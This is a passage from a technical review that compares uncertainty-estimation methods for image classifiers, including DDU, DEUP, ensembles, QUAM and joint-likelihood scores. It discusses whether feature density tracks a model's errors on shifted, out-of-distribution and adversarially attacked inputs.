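DDU's results are harder to interpret because it failed at both tasks. It detected house numbers far better in the original tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, whose network was also more accurate (about 96%, against 88.4% here). The failures may mean only that this version of DDU worked badly, so they do not show that DDU responds to shift instead of error.

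Pooling severities also makes the test easier for a score that responds only to corruption. Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 100 clean images and 50 of 100 corrupted ones, and a method gives every corrupted image the same high score and every clean image the same low score. The score cannot separate errors from correct predictions within either group, but its pooled error AUROC is 0.74 because most of the errors are on corrupted images. A moderately high AUROC on pooled data is therefore weak evidence that a score can pick out individual errors, and DDU's 0.673 is below even the 0.74 in this example.

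The same example shows that a score can rank errors poorly without falling as the error rate rises. The mean score and the error rate are both higher on the corrupted images than on the clean ones, even though the score is useless for choosing which corrupted images to trust.

### Street scenes at dusk

Postels and colleagues then tested semantic segmentation. On corrupted street photographs, DDU detected misclassified pixels with an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.815 for softmax entropy. For a more realistic test, they used CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained on midday scenes, then lowered the sun in steps to five degrees below the horizon and added rain in four stages.

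There, DDU's AUROC was 0.467 and its rAULC was −0.038, so misclassified pixels tended to have slightly lower scores than correctly classified ones even without an attacker. Softmax entropy scored 0.854 and 0.818 on the same measures, and MIR scored 0.744 and 0.619. DDU's result is close to chance, so it is better described as a failure to rank errors than as a strong inverse relation. It also doesn't show whether the mean score fell as the scenes grew darker.

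One possible cause is that the networks tended to label the whole sky as a building in the darkest scenes, and a mistake covering so many pixels strongly affects the result. Large, even areas might produce short feature vectors, which Müller and Hein found can be scored as familiar. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the better segmentation result that Mukhoti and colleagues obtained for DDU, since they used natural photographs without an added shift.

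Postels and colleagues explain more generally that a feature vector's position carries some information about whether the prediction is right, but also much that is unrelated to correctness. Of the deterministic methods they tested, SNGP was the only one that matched or beat softmax entropy throughout. It was also the only one that derives its uncertainty from the predictive distribution.

In a test on handwritten digits rotated by up to 180 degrees, which varied the strength of each method's constraint on the features, only MIR ranked errors clearly better as its constraint became stronger. Strengthening DDU's spectral normalisation brought no clear improvement, which weakens the case that better distance preservation alone would make the density follow error.

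### A detector that cannot rank errors

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared nineteen methods on thirteen tasks. On ImageNet, they gave every method the same pretrained ResNet-50 and tuned each method's settings on validation data. Their OOD images were ImageNet photographs, mildly corrupted at the second of five severity levels.

A detector based on Mahalanobis distances separated corrupted from clean images better than any other method tested. On clean images, however, its score did not separate the network's right predictions from its wrong ones, while most other methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of softmax's. Its score was also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, whereas almost every other method's score had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues see this as a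 strength, because the detector can be paired with a second score to separate unfamiliarity from ambiguity.

This is strong evidence that a feature-based score can detect shift without following the model's error, but the detector had the advantage of being the only method trained on these corruptions at this severity. Its lead disappeared at the next severity level. DDU, which had no such training, came last on the same task, with an AUROC of 0.675.

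Detecting corrupted images also differs from detecting house numbers. Corruption lowered the network's accuracy by 27%, so the network still classified more than half of the corrupted images correctly. A perfect OOD detector would flag every corrupted image, so a user who relied on it would reject many correct predictions.

The benchmark is also a reason for caution about OC's poor result on CIFAR-10, because a method's ranking evidently depends a great deal on the data, training and settings. In the benchmark, evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, predicted correctness on ImageNet far better than softmax did. But in the comparison by Durasov and colleagues, the same kind of method had an rAULC of 0.596 on CIFAR-10, almost as low as OC's 0.583.

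### Unfamiliar movements in brain signals

Density scores do not always detect unfamiliar inputs either. Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, 2026) studied brain–computer interfaces that use electrical signals from the scalp to classify the movement a person imagines or makes. For each person, they trained a network on three of four classes, such as left hand, right hand and feet, and tested whether the uncertainty was higher for the missing class. They repeated this for every class in three datasets.

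| Dataset | DDU | Softmax | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014 | 0.519 | 0.547 | 0.597 | 0.542 |
| Schirrmeister2017 | 0.504 | 0.545 | 0.737 | 0.580 |
| Stieger2021 | 0.489 | 0.665 | 0.679 | 0.686 |

These are median AUROC values for OOD detection. On all three datasets, DDU was close to chance and did worse than plain softmax scores. In the second dataset, the middle half of its AUROC values spanned 0.39, so the score probably worked for some people and movements and ranked inputs backwards for others.

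For softmax, dropout and ensembles, detection of unfamiliar movements was better for people whose familiar movements the network classified well. For DDU, detection and classification performance were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.05 and 0.08. The classifiers reached AUROC values of 0.837, 0.958 and 0.912 on the familiar classes, so the features must have contained useful information about the movements, but their density did not reveal unfamiliar ones.

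Mulder and colleagues suggest that scalp recordings are so noisy that familiar signals also fall in sparse regions. DDU had its lowest median on Stieger2021, which has about three times as many recordings per class as the other two datasets. This counts against a shortage of training data as the explanation, even though DDU has to estimate a covariance matrix for each class. The main experiments applied spectral normalisation to only one layer, unlike the original DDU, but the team found no statistically significant difference in detection when they ran the original design.

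The experiment did not measure error ranking, so DDU might still have separated right from wrong predictions on familiar movements. But the result limits the claim that density scores mainly respond to input shift, because even a change as basic as a new class of movement barely affected this score.

### Better results for DDU on clean photographs

The most favourable recent evidence for DDU comes from Paplhám and colleagues, who tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H. This dataset adds about fifty human labels to each CIFAR-10 test image, which makes it possible to split the model's expected loss on an image in two:

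expected loss = loss of the best possible prediction + regret

Regret is the part of the expected loss that a better model could avoid. Suppose people split evenly between cat and dog on one image, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Its expected log loss is 0.69, but its regret is zero. On another image, everyone agrees on cat, and the model gives cat a probability of 0.55. Its loss is 0.60, all of it regret. A user who wants few mistakes should reject the first image before the second, but a user looking for what the model has failed to learn should examine the second first.

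Paplhám and colleagues measured both kinds of ranking by accepting images in order of increasing uncertainty and averaging the loss, or the regret, over all possible cut-offs. They rescaled the results so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random one scores 1, which means lower is better, unlike with rAULC. The table gives values for the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. NatPN is related to DDU but learns the density of the features with a neural network instead of fitting Gaussians.

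| Score | OOD AUROC, CIFAR-100 | OOD AUROC, other sources | Error ranking | Regret ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU, density | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.311 | 0.089 |
| DDU's network, class probabilities | – | – | 0.340 | 0.084 |
| Ensemble, epistemic part | 0.902 | 0.929 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | – | – | 0.275 | 0.066 |
| NatPN, density | 0.256 | 0.219 | 2.179 | 2.862 |

DDU's density ranked errors well on these images. It did better than the same network's class probabilities, also under log loss (0.479 against 0.552) and the Brier loss, a squared error on the probabilities (0.348 against 0.383). Every image in the error test was an unaltered CIFAR-10 photograph, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that feature density responds only to input shift. The DDU network was also 95.2% accurate and good at OOD detection, so the method seems to have worked here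 much more as Mukhoti and colleagues intended than it did for Postels and colleagues.

DDU's lead over the ensemble is less impressive than it looks. Under the 0/1 loss, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is zero whenever all its networks choose the same class, so many images are tied. Anyone who wanted to avoid mistakes would use the ensemble's total uncertainty, which ranked errors better than DDU under all three losses. If every method uses its total uncertainty, DDU drops from fourth to sixth of fourteen in ranking errors under the 0/1 loss.

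NatPN's density score moved against the model's error on clean data. The classifier was 94.7% accurate, but accepting the images with the lowest epistemic scores gave more mistakes than accepting images at random. NatPN also scored most out-of-distribution (OOD) images as more familiar than the test images, so it differs from a score that detects shift but ignores error. The OOD results varied little between training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though a problem with the implementation or settings is possible.

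Across the fourteen methods, OOD detection performance was a poor guide to how well a method ranked errors. The rank correlation between the two was 0.40 with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data and 0.16 with the other sources. With so few methods, a correlation below 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a moderate link could still exist.

The density and the class probabilities also complement each other. Paplhám and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of the two that came closest to the best achievable trade-off between accepting many images and keeping both loss and regret low. Under log loss, the sum reduced DDU's distance from that optimum by 17% compared with its better single score. The median reduction across all methods was 6%. They chose the weights using the test labels, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

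The CIFAR-10H results don't show whether DDU tracks ignorance separately from error, because regret made up 69% of the expected loss under log loss, and ranking images by regret gave almost the same result as ranking them by expected loss. The two quantities differed more on Treeversity#6, a tree-species dataset with several human labels per image. When the networks learned from all the labels instead of a single one, regret made up only 23% of the loss, and the methods that ranked errors best were often not the ones that ranked regret best.

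DDU did worst in active learning. Starting with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and adding 1,000 at a time, the network that selected images by low density had an average accuracy of 67.3% over nine rounds. The same kind of network averaged 73.3% when it selected images using its class probabilities, and an ordinary network with randomly chosen images averaged 77.6%. The density estimate may have been too poor to guide the selection because there were only about 100 images per class at the start, but DDU succeeded on handwritten digits with even fewer. The result is also weak evidence about error ranking. On most of the other image datasets, Paplhám and colleagues found that selecting images by their true regret worked no better than selecting them at random, because labelling the image on which a model is most wrong need not improve it most on the others.

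## Is distance from the training data the same as epistemic uncertainty?

DDU's density ranked errors well on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, but its ranking was close to chance in simulated street scenes at dusk. Whether such results count for or against density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty depends on what the term means. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call epistemic uncertainty the reducible part of the total uncertainty. Few researchers dispute that description, but they disagree about the formula. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have defined it using density, information and variance, which are different quantities.

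### Scarcity, disagreement and excess risk

An attack can move a photograph of a truck into the middle of the bird cluster, so that the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.99 and "truck" 0.01. A person would still see a truck.

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz define epistemic uncertainty by scarcity. They describe it as inversely proportional to the density p of the training examples:

u(x) ∝ 1/p(x)

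DDU replaces p(x) with the feature density q(φ(x)), and its score, −log q(φ(x)), ranks inputs in the same order as 1/q. Certificates do not estimate a density, but Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz present them as a generalisation of the distance to the nearest training features. If epistemic uncertainty means scarcity in feature space, the attacked truck has very little of it.

Another definition starts from the models that fit the training data. If those models give different answers for an input, the data have not settled the answer. With M models whose class probabilities are p_1 to p_M, and whose average is p̄, the usual measure of their disagreement is the mutual information

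I(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

where H is the entropy. A weather forecaster can be sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a rough guess from little data. Mutual information keeps these situations apart. If every forecaster says 50%, it is zero, because they agree about the odds. If half of them say 0% and half say 100%, it is 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes.

For the attacked truck, the answer depends on the other models. If the attacker fooled one network of five and the other four still give "truck" 0.99, the mutual information is 0.45, but it is zero if the same picture fools all five equally.

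Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that mutual information is not highest when the learner knows nothing. For example, complete ignorance about the chance of rain is commonly represented by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, but the mutual information is then only 0.19. Bickford Smith and colleagues add that mutual information only estimates how much a model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and show that the estimate can be far off even in very simple models.

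Excess risk compares the model with the world instead of with other models. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define it for a model f as

ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x)

R is the model's expected loss over the labels that x can have, and A is the loss of the best possible predictor, which no amount of data could reduce. Paplhám and colleagues call the excess risk, R − A, regret. The attacked truck is clearly a truck, so A is zero and the excess risk under log loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. A typical correct prediction with 99% confidence has an excess risk of 0.01.

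The same picture has low, variable or high epistemic uncertainty, depending on the definition. Lahlou and colleagues prefer excess risk because it also includes mistakes caused by the model's own limits. If all the networks in an ensemble fail in the same way, they disagree little, however wrong they are.

The objection to excess risk is that it measures error, and a model can be wrong without being uncertain. Bickford Smith and colleagues define a model's uncertainty as the loss it should expect if its own probabilities were right. For the attacked truck, the model's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, so its expected loss is their entropy, 0.056, while its actual loss is 4.6. They therefore keep uncertainty and performance strictly separate, and argue that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign that a model deserves trust. In their view, measuring excess risk requires labels from outside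 the model.

### DEUP: learning to predict the error

DEUP, short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, uses such labels. It works in three steps:

1. Train the main model, then record its loss on labelled inputs that it did not train on.
2. Train a second model e(x) to predict that loss.
3. Subtract an estimate a(x) of the aleatoric uncertainty, which gives the score u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero when it cannot be estimated, as they did for image classification, so the score includes all of the expected loss.

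An error predictor trained only on errors from familiar images has little basis for predicting errors on unfamiliar ones. Lahlou and colleagues therefore trained five classifiers on eight CIFAR-10 classes each and recorded each classifier's errors on the two classes left out of its training. In place of the images, the error predictor received a log density, a variance from DUE (a relative of DDU that puts a Gaussian process on top of the features) and a marker for whether the image had been in the training data.

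They then measured the rank correlation between each score and the actual loss, using house numbers as unfamiliar images. The classifiers gave each class a separate yes-or-no probability, so the correct answer for a house number was "no" for all ten classes, and the loss was large if the network gave any class a high probability.

| Score | Rank correlation with loss | AUROC for house numbers |
|---|---|---|
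| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DUE | 0.378 | 0.929 |
| DUQ | 0.376 | 0.927 |
| Log density alone | 0.305 | – |
| MC dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |

DEUP and the ensemble were equally good at OOD detection, but DEUP's scores tracked the loss more closely. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, Lahlou and colleagues found that DEUP's rank correlation with error was higher than every baseline's for all 16 corruptions tested. In predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, the correlation between predicted uncertainty and error was 0.47 for DEUP, 0.30 for an ensemble and 0.12 for DUE. These are clear improvements, though a correlation of 0.43 still means that many images are ranked in the wrong order.

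In one of the smaller experiments, the error predictor received only the log density and the marker, and the rank correlation rose from 0.305 to 0.403. New test images all have the same marker, so the predictor could rank them only by using their density. If it had always predicted more error at lower density, the ranking and the correlation would not have changed. Unless the two figures come from different density models, the predictor must have learned that error sometimes falls as density falls. The density contained information about error that is lost when lower density is always taken to mean higher uncertainty.

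DEUP might not detect the attacked truck. If the truck's density and variance match those of an ordinary bird, the error predictor gives both pictures the same score. Adding the image as an input might help with attacks, but it lowered the correlation on house numbers from 0.419 to 0.382. Excess risk is high for the truck by definition, but DEUP estimates it from the errors it was trained on, so the error data would also have to include attacked images, and probably attacks like those the model will face.

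### The case for density

Mukhoti and colleagues call feature density a proxy for epistemic uncertainty "under important assumptions about the feature space", chiefly the two-sided distance condition. The upper bound means that an input whose features are far from those of the training images is itself far from those images, by at least the feature distance divided by K_U, so the model has no similar example to support its prediction. The lower bound means that an input whose features are close to those of a training image is itself close to that image, within the feature distance divided by K_L. That image is good support for the prediction if class probabilities change only gradually as the image changes.

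With such a feature map, a scarcity of nearby training data would be a reasonable proxy for epistemic uncertainty. But the guaranteed K_L is tiny, about eight billionths for a ResNet-18 with a spectral normalisation coefficient of 0.95. A feature distance of 1 then guarantees only that the two pictures are within about 120 million of each other, when any two pictures of 3,072 values between 0 and 1 are at most about 55 apart. The guarantee therefore adds no information, and the argument depends on how real networks behave.

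A defender can also reply that attacks are an unfair test, since DDU's developers designed and tested it for natural unfamiliar inputs. This is a good defence of DDU but a weaker one of OC. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz list detecting and defending against adversaries in their introduction as reasons for a model to abstain, although their experiments tested only unfamiliar classes.

A better defence is that the feature map is at fault. If an attacked truck and a real bird have the same features, every function of those features gives them the same value, so neither a density, however well fitted, nor the classifier's last layer could separate them. In the one-feature example with clusters at −3 and 3, the classifier is the best possible for that feature. Nearly every training input at z = −3 belongs to the class that is wrong for the attacked image, so an observer who saw only z would also predict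 that class and would be right to be confident. The loss is 18 because the earlier layers map the image to z = −3.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a feature map can limit detection even without an attack. They trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features, although a real detector has no access to the unfamiliar ones. When the task was to separate ImageNet from a closely related set of unfamiliar images, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest network they tried, which had been trained on internet-scale data. A non-linear detector might do somewhat better, but the result supports the claim that some failures cannot be fixed at the last layer.

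This defence explains the failure but doesn't remove it. A user wants to know whether to trust the model's answer for a picture, and a score that is correct about the features can still mislead about the picture. DDU also includes requirements for the feature map, so defects in that map count against the whole method.

### The case against density

Some of the objections apply even when the density is exactly right. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the formula for how a density changes when an invertible function f re-codes the data:

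p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume there. The density drops where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. The re-coding loses no information, but it can change which of two points has the higher density. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some re-coding gives every point any chosen density, and that it needs to alter only one coordinate.

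A classifier with 512 features and ten classes computes its logits from at most ten directions in feature space, so at least 502 directions have no effect on its predictions. Changing how the network encodes inputs along just one of these unused directions could give any input, including the attacked truck, a high or low density without changing any prediction. Two networks could therefore make the same prediction for every picture but rank the pictures by density in opposite orders.

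DDU is partly protected against re-coding of the features. A linear re-coding, such as a rotation or a change of units, leaves the Mahalanobis distances unchanged and shifts every class's log density by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. The distance condition also rules out extreme re-codings, but mild ones can still have a large effect when there are many dimensions. Stretching one region by 10% more than another in all 512 directions changes their relative log density by 49, whereas the DDU score has a standard deviation of only 16 among typical members of a Gaussian class.

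Changing a feature's units can change OC. In the earlier two-feature example, the single certificate pointed along the second feature, where the training values were small. If we multiply that feature by 100 and divide its weight in the last layer by 100, no prediction changes. But the feature's mean square rises from 0.01 to 100, above the first feature's 21, so the certificate switches to the first feature. The vector that was five standard deviations off then gets the same score as the centre of class A.

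The ratio of two densities does not have this problem, because the stretching factor cancels. But the second density must describe the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, which the user has to assume. Li and colleagues give an example with familiar data centred on 0 and unfamiliar data centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, gives 0.921 because it ranks the points from left to right. They saw the same conflict in the features of an ImageNet network, where moving the fitted covariance matrices towards the identity matrix made the Gaussians describe the familiar features worse but detect unfamiliar images better.

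Density also reflects the proportion of training examples in a region, whereas learning depends on their number. Suppose 1% of the training photographs show trucks at night. A training set of 1,000 has ten of them, and a set of one million has 10,000. With a fixed feature map, the density around night-time trucks is about the same in both cases, so DDU would keep scoring them as unusual even after the network had learned to recognise them. By contrast, Jain and Bates (2025) prove in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, provided that some setting of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, the density of the test images did rise with more data, but this probably reflects better features and better-fitted Gaussians, since a density cannot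 rise everywhere at once.

Li and colleagues argue against using mutual information to detect OOD inputs because it shrinks as training data grows. With unlimited data, the models would all agree, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their experiment with a three-class classifier, detection got worse as the training set grew. If unfamiliarity can remain when disagreement disappears, the two are different quantities, whichever one is called "epistemic".

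An input's features can be misleadingly close to the training data even without an attack. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with those of the cats, a case of feature collapse, and a Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Like the attacked truck, the dogs fell in a region full of training data, even though the model had not been trained on dogs.

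### Which inputs a density score confuses

A density score measures how familiar an input's features are, not whether the model's prediction is right.

| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar features | Low score, as it should be: an ordinary truck | Low score, a missed error: the attacked truck, or a dog that the network calls a cat |
| Unfamiliar features | High score, a needless rejection: a slightly blurred truck | High score, as it should be: a house number |

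The score cannot separate the two cells in the same row, but it can still correlate with error if most inputs fall into the cells where the score is appropriate. Suppose that of 1,000 inputs, 880 are familiar and predicted correctly, 20 are familiar and predicted incorrectly, 60 are unfamiliar and predicted correctly, and 40 are unfamiliar and predicted incorrectly. Rejecting the 100 unfamiliar inputs catches 40 of the 60 errors and lowers the error rate among accepted answers from 6% to 2.2%.

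If an attacker now alters 200 familiar, correctly predicted inputs so that they stay familiar but the model gets them wrong, and moves 30 of the unfamiliar errors into familiar regions, the overall error rate rises from 6% to 26%, while the number of rejections falls from 100 to 70. Among accepted answers, 27% are now wrong, compared with 14% among rejected ones, so the user would do better to trust the rejected answers. The score is still defined the same way, but its link with error depended on how many inputs fell into each cell, and the attack changed those counts.

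### Does one reversal refute the epistemic reading?

If epistemic uncertainty is defined as scarcity of training data in feature space, density measures it by definition, and no attack can show otherwise. The attacked truck then has low epistemic uncertainty, even though the model misclassifies it with high confidence. This definition is consistent, but under it low epistemic uncertainty is no longer a reason to trust a prediction, and people want the score mainly to decide which predictions to trust.

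A more substantial claim, that density tracks reducible error on every input, is false. The dogs that look like cats to the network are a counterexample, because they can have high density even though more data would fix the error. An attacked image whose score fell while its loss rose would be another, provided that its label is still obvious, so that the error is not aleatoric, and that some further training data could remove the error.

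For attacked images, the word "reducible" in the last condition is ambiguous unless we specify which new data would be collected. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the reducible part of a model's uncertainty depends on this choice, and the same is true of its errors. More ordinary photographs of trucks might do little to help the model classify the attacked truck, while attacked trucks with correct labels can help a great deal. The hardened network in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* still classified more than half of its images correctly under PGD. Someone who plans to collect only ordinary photographs could fairly say that density was never meant to predict this kind of error.

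The most modest claim is that, with a suitable network, density is a useful proxy for ignorance on natural inputs. A reversal under attack limits this claim to inputs that nobody has tampered with, but does not refute it. Failures on untouched data count for more, and the most direct test is active learning, because it checks whether labelling low-density inputs improves the model. The results are mixed. Mukhoti and colleagues needed about a third fewer labels when they chose digits by low density than when they used softmax entropy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Paplhám and colleagues, the network that chose images by density was on average about ten percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen images. The proxy seems to hold for some combinations of network and data and fail for others, and users cannot tell from the density alone which case they are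 in.

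## Which measures follow error better under attack, and how can a score be tested?

Scores based on a model's predictions can also fall as its error rises, so replacing DDU or OC with the entropy of the class probabilities does not solve the problem. With two classes, the entropy and the loss both depend only on the probability that the model gives the true class. The table shows how they change as an attack lowers that probability.

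| Probability of the true class | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.008 |

With two classes, entropy rises with the loss up to the decision boundary, then falls as the loss keeps rising. With more classes this relationship is weaker, because the lost probability can spread over several wrong classes, but entropy still ends up low if the model puts nearly all the probability on one of them.

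Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, observed both halves of this pattern. They trained ten networks on each of four image datasets and attacked one of the ten at ε = 8/255. They compared images that this network classified correctly with attacked versions that fooled it. The network's entropy tended to rise after FGSM, a one-step attack, and fall after PGD, which takes many steps. Entropy detected the PGD images worse than chance.

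The same happens in much larger models. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, PGD with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 cut CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 64% to under 4%, and entropy also fell on most of the datasets. The effect is not specific to PGD, since it also occurred under the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

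By contrast, the dropout score in the landmine study, *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, rose under attack. It increased greatly under PGD, and under FGSM it rose from 0.222 on the clean picture to 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 at ε = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. But all of these values come from one simulated picture of a grenade, and the study warns that other attacks may not produce the same trend. When Feinman and colleagues ran a long attack on CIFAR-10, dropout uncertainty fell for 96% of the images.

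The landmine score may also have risen for a reason unrelated to doubt. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so values as high as 5.614 suggest that the study measured the variance of the logits. Its only dropout layer sits just before the last layer. If that layer drops each feature z_i with probability r and rescales the rest, the variance of the logit for class c is

Var(a_c) = r/(1 − r) · Σ w_ci² z_i²

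where w_ci is the weight of feature i for class c. Doubling every feature quadruples this variance, even though it usually makes the prediction more confident. An attack that lengthened the feature vector would therefore raise the score whether or not the runs disagreed about the class.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble can reveal a confident mistake if its other members do not share it. To measure the uncertainty of one network's prediction p, average its divergence from the predictions p_1 to p_M of the others:

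D(x) = (1/M) Σ_m KL(p ‖ p_m), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p(c) log(p(c)/q(c))

One network classifies the attacked truck as a bird with 99% probability. If four other networks still assign 99% to "truck", D is 4.50, while the fooled network's entropy is only 0.056. If the attack also fools two of those four, D drops to 2.25, and if it fools all five equally, D is zero.

No measure was best against both attacks. Measures of disagreement detected PGD images best, but after FGSM they did worse than the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. Schweighofer and colleagues also found that D best detected one network's mistakes on clean images. When they accepted the most certain half of the images, then gradually more, average accuracy was 88.2% using D, 87.5% using the network's own entropy, and 79.7% without any ranking. When the ensemble's average made the predictions, measures built around that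 average worked better, so a score should describe the model whose answer the user receives.

These results apply to an attacker who targets only one of the ten networks. Schweighofer and colleagues expect an attack on the average prediction to give similar results, since adversarial images often fool other networks of similar design. This is doubtful for disagreement, because an attacker with access to the whole ensemble can try to fool every network in the same way. The defence also requires the user to train and run ten networks instead of one.

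### Searching for a model that disagrees

Ensemble members may agree simply because they learned to rely on the same parts of the image. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, proposed searching for disagreement deliberately. Their method, QUAM, starts from the trained model and changes its weights until it gives a different answer for a particular test image while still fitting the training data. "Adversarial" here refers to the altered model, not to any change in the image.

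With w for the original weights and v for the altered ones, the search minimises

−D(p_w(x), p_v(x)) + c · (L_train(v) − L_train(w) − γ)

The first term rewards a prediction for the test image x that differs from the original model's, as measured by a divergence D such as KL. The second penalises a training loss more than γ above the original, with a weight c that grows during the search. QUAM runs one search per class, each pushing the prediction towards that class. It then averages the divergences of the models it finds, giving more weight to those that fit the training data better. If a model that fits well assigns the image to a different class, the training data do not determine the image's class.

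Schweighofer and colleagues tested QUAM on ImageNet with EfficientNet. The table gives AUROC values for the epistemic scores of dropout, an ensemble and QUAM, and for the original network's entropy.

| Images to detect | Network's entropy | Dropout | Ensemble | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O, classes outside ImageNet | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| ImageNet-A, hard natural photographs | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
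| Misclassified ImageNet photographs | 0.867 | 0.796 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

The last row measures error ranking directly. On this measure, dropout and the ensemble did worse than plain entropy, and QUAM did better. This is good evidence that a targeted search finds uncertainty that ensembles miss, but the table doesn't test computed noise because every image in it is an unaltered photograph.

There is also reason to doubt that this version of QUAM would withstand an attack, because the ImageNet experiments changed only the last layer to save compute. No last layer can separate an attacked truck from birds with the same features, so a model that gets the truck right would misclassify those birds, and the search would reject it. A search over all the weights could find a model that classifies both correctly, because the earlier layers could learn to give them different features.

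Such a search must be repeated for every test image, and with 1,000 classes it may involve 1,000 separate runs. But QUAM beat dropout on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A even when both had the same small compute budget and QUAM searched only the most probable classes. Scoring both datasets with the full search took less compute than training one more ensemble member.

### Scoring the input and the answer together

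DDU asks whether the features are common. A joint score asks whether the input and the model's answer are common as a pair. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, use the likelihood of that pair, which splits into two parts:

log p(x, y_pred) = log p(x) + log p(y_pred | x)

The first part of the joint score measures how usual the input is, and the second measures how well the answer fits it. ZigZag also feeds the answer back into the calculation. Unlike DEUP, the joint score needs no record of the model's past errors. Raonić and colleagues estimate the likelihood with a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. They train it on correct input–output pairs, separately from the model that makes the predictions.

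Their argument for a link with error begins with averages. If a model's average loss is δ, then for any α between 0 and 1 at most a fraction δ^(1−α) of inputs can have a loss above δ^α. With an average loss of 0.0001 and α = ½, no more than 1% of inputs can have a loss above 0.01. With some further assumptions about the data, they derive an approximate limit on the loss ℓ of most inputs:

log ℓ ≤ α log δ − log p(x, y_pred) + a small term

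A high likelihood implies a low loss, but the loss can also be low when the likelihood is low. The paper calls this relation heuristic and relies on experiments to support it.

In the clearest experiment, on simulated fluid flows, the joint likelihood of the input and prediction followed the prediction error closely, whereas the likelihood of the input alone did not correlate with it. One family of flows had the highest input likelihoods but still produced large errors, because the inputs looked ordinary but the flow that followed was hard to predict. The joint likelihood detected large errors with an AUROC of 0.992.

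Raonić and colleagues obtained the same AUROC for humidity forecasts from a model trained on South America and tested there and on other regions. The AUROC was 0.936 for simulated waves and 0.808 for outlining brain tumours, where the test included types of scan absent from the model's training data. Computing a score takes a fraction of a second and was considerably faster than dropout in the wave experiment. Most of the computation goes into training the diffusion model.

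All of these tests used natural or simulated shifts. The theory gives little assurance about attacks because its limit on the loss covers most inputs drawn from the training distribution, and an attacker can choose the exceptions. Still, a picture of a truck paired with the answer "bird" should be unlikely, so moving the image's features into the bird cluster would no longer be enough to lower the score.

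That advantage depends on working with the image itself. In the one-feature example with clusters at −3 and 3, a feature at the centre of the wrong cluster gets the wrong prediction, and that prediction matches the feature perfectly. The negative log of their joint density is 1.61, the same as the DDU score. For other feature values, the two scores differ by at most 0.69. Adding the prediction to a feature density would therefore barely change how the score behaves under attack.

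### Training on attacked images

Another approach, adversarial training, changes the classifier instead of the score. It attacks each batch of training images and teaches the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) asked whether this also makes entropy harder to manipulate.

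They considered two classes and unlimited data, with z the true probability of the first class for some input. Ordinary training converges to a predicted probability a = z. If an attacker can shift the prediction by up to β in either direction, adversarial training minimises

−z log(a − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − a − β)

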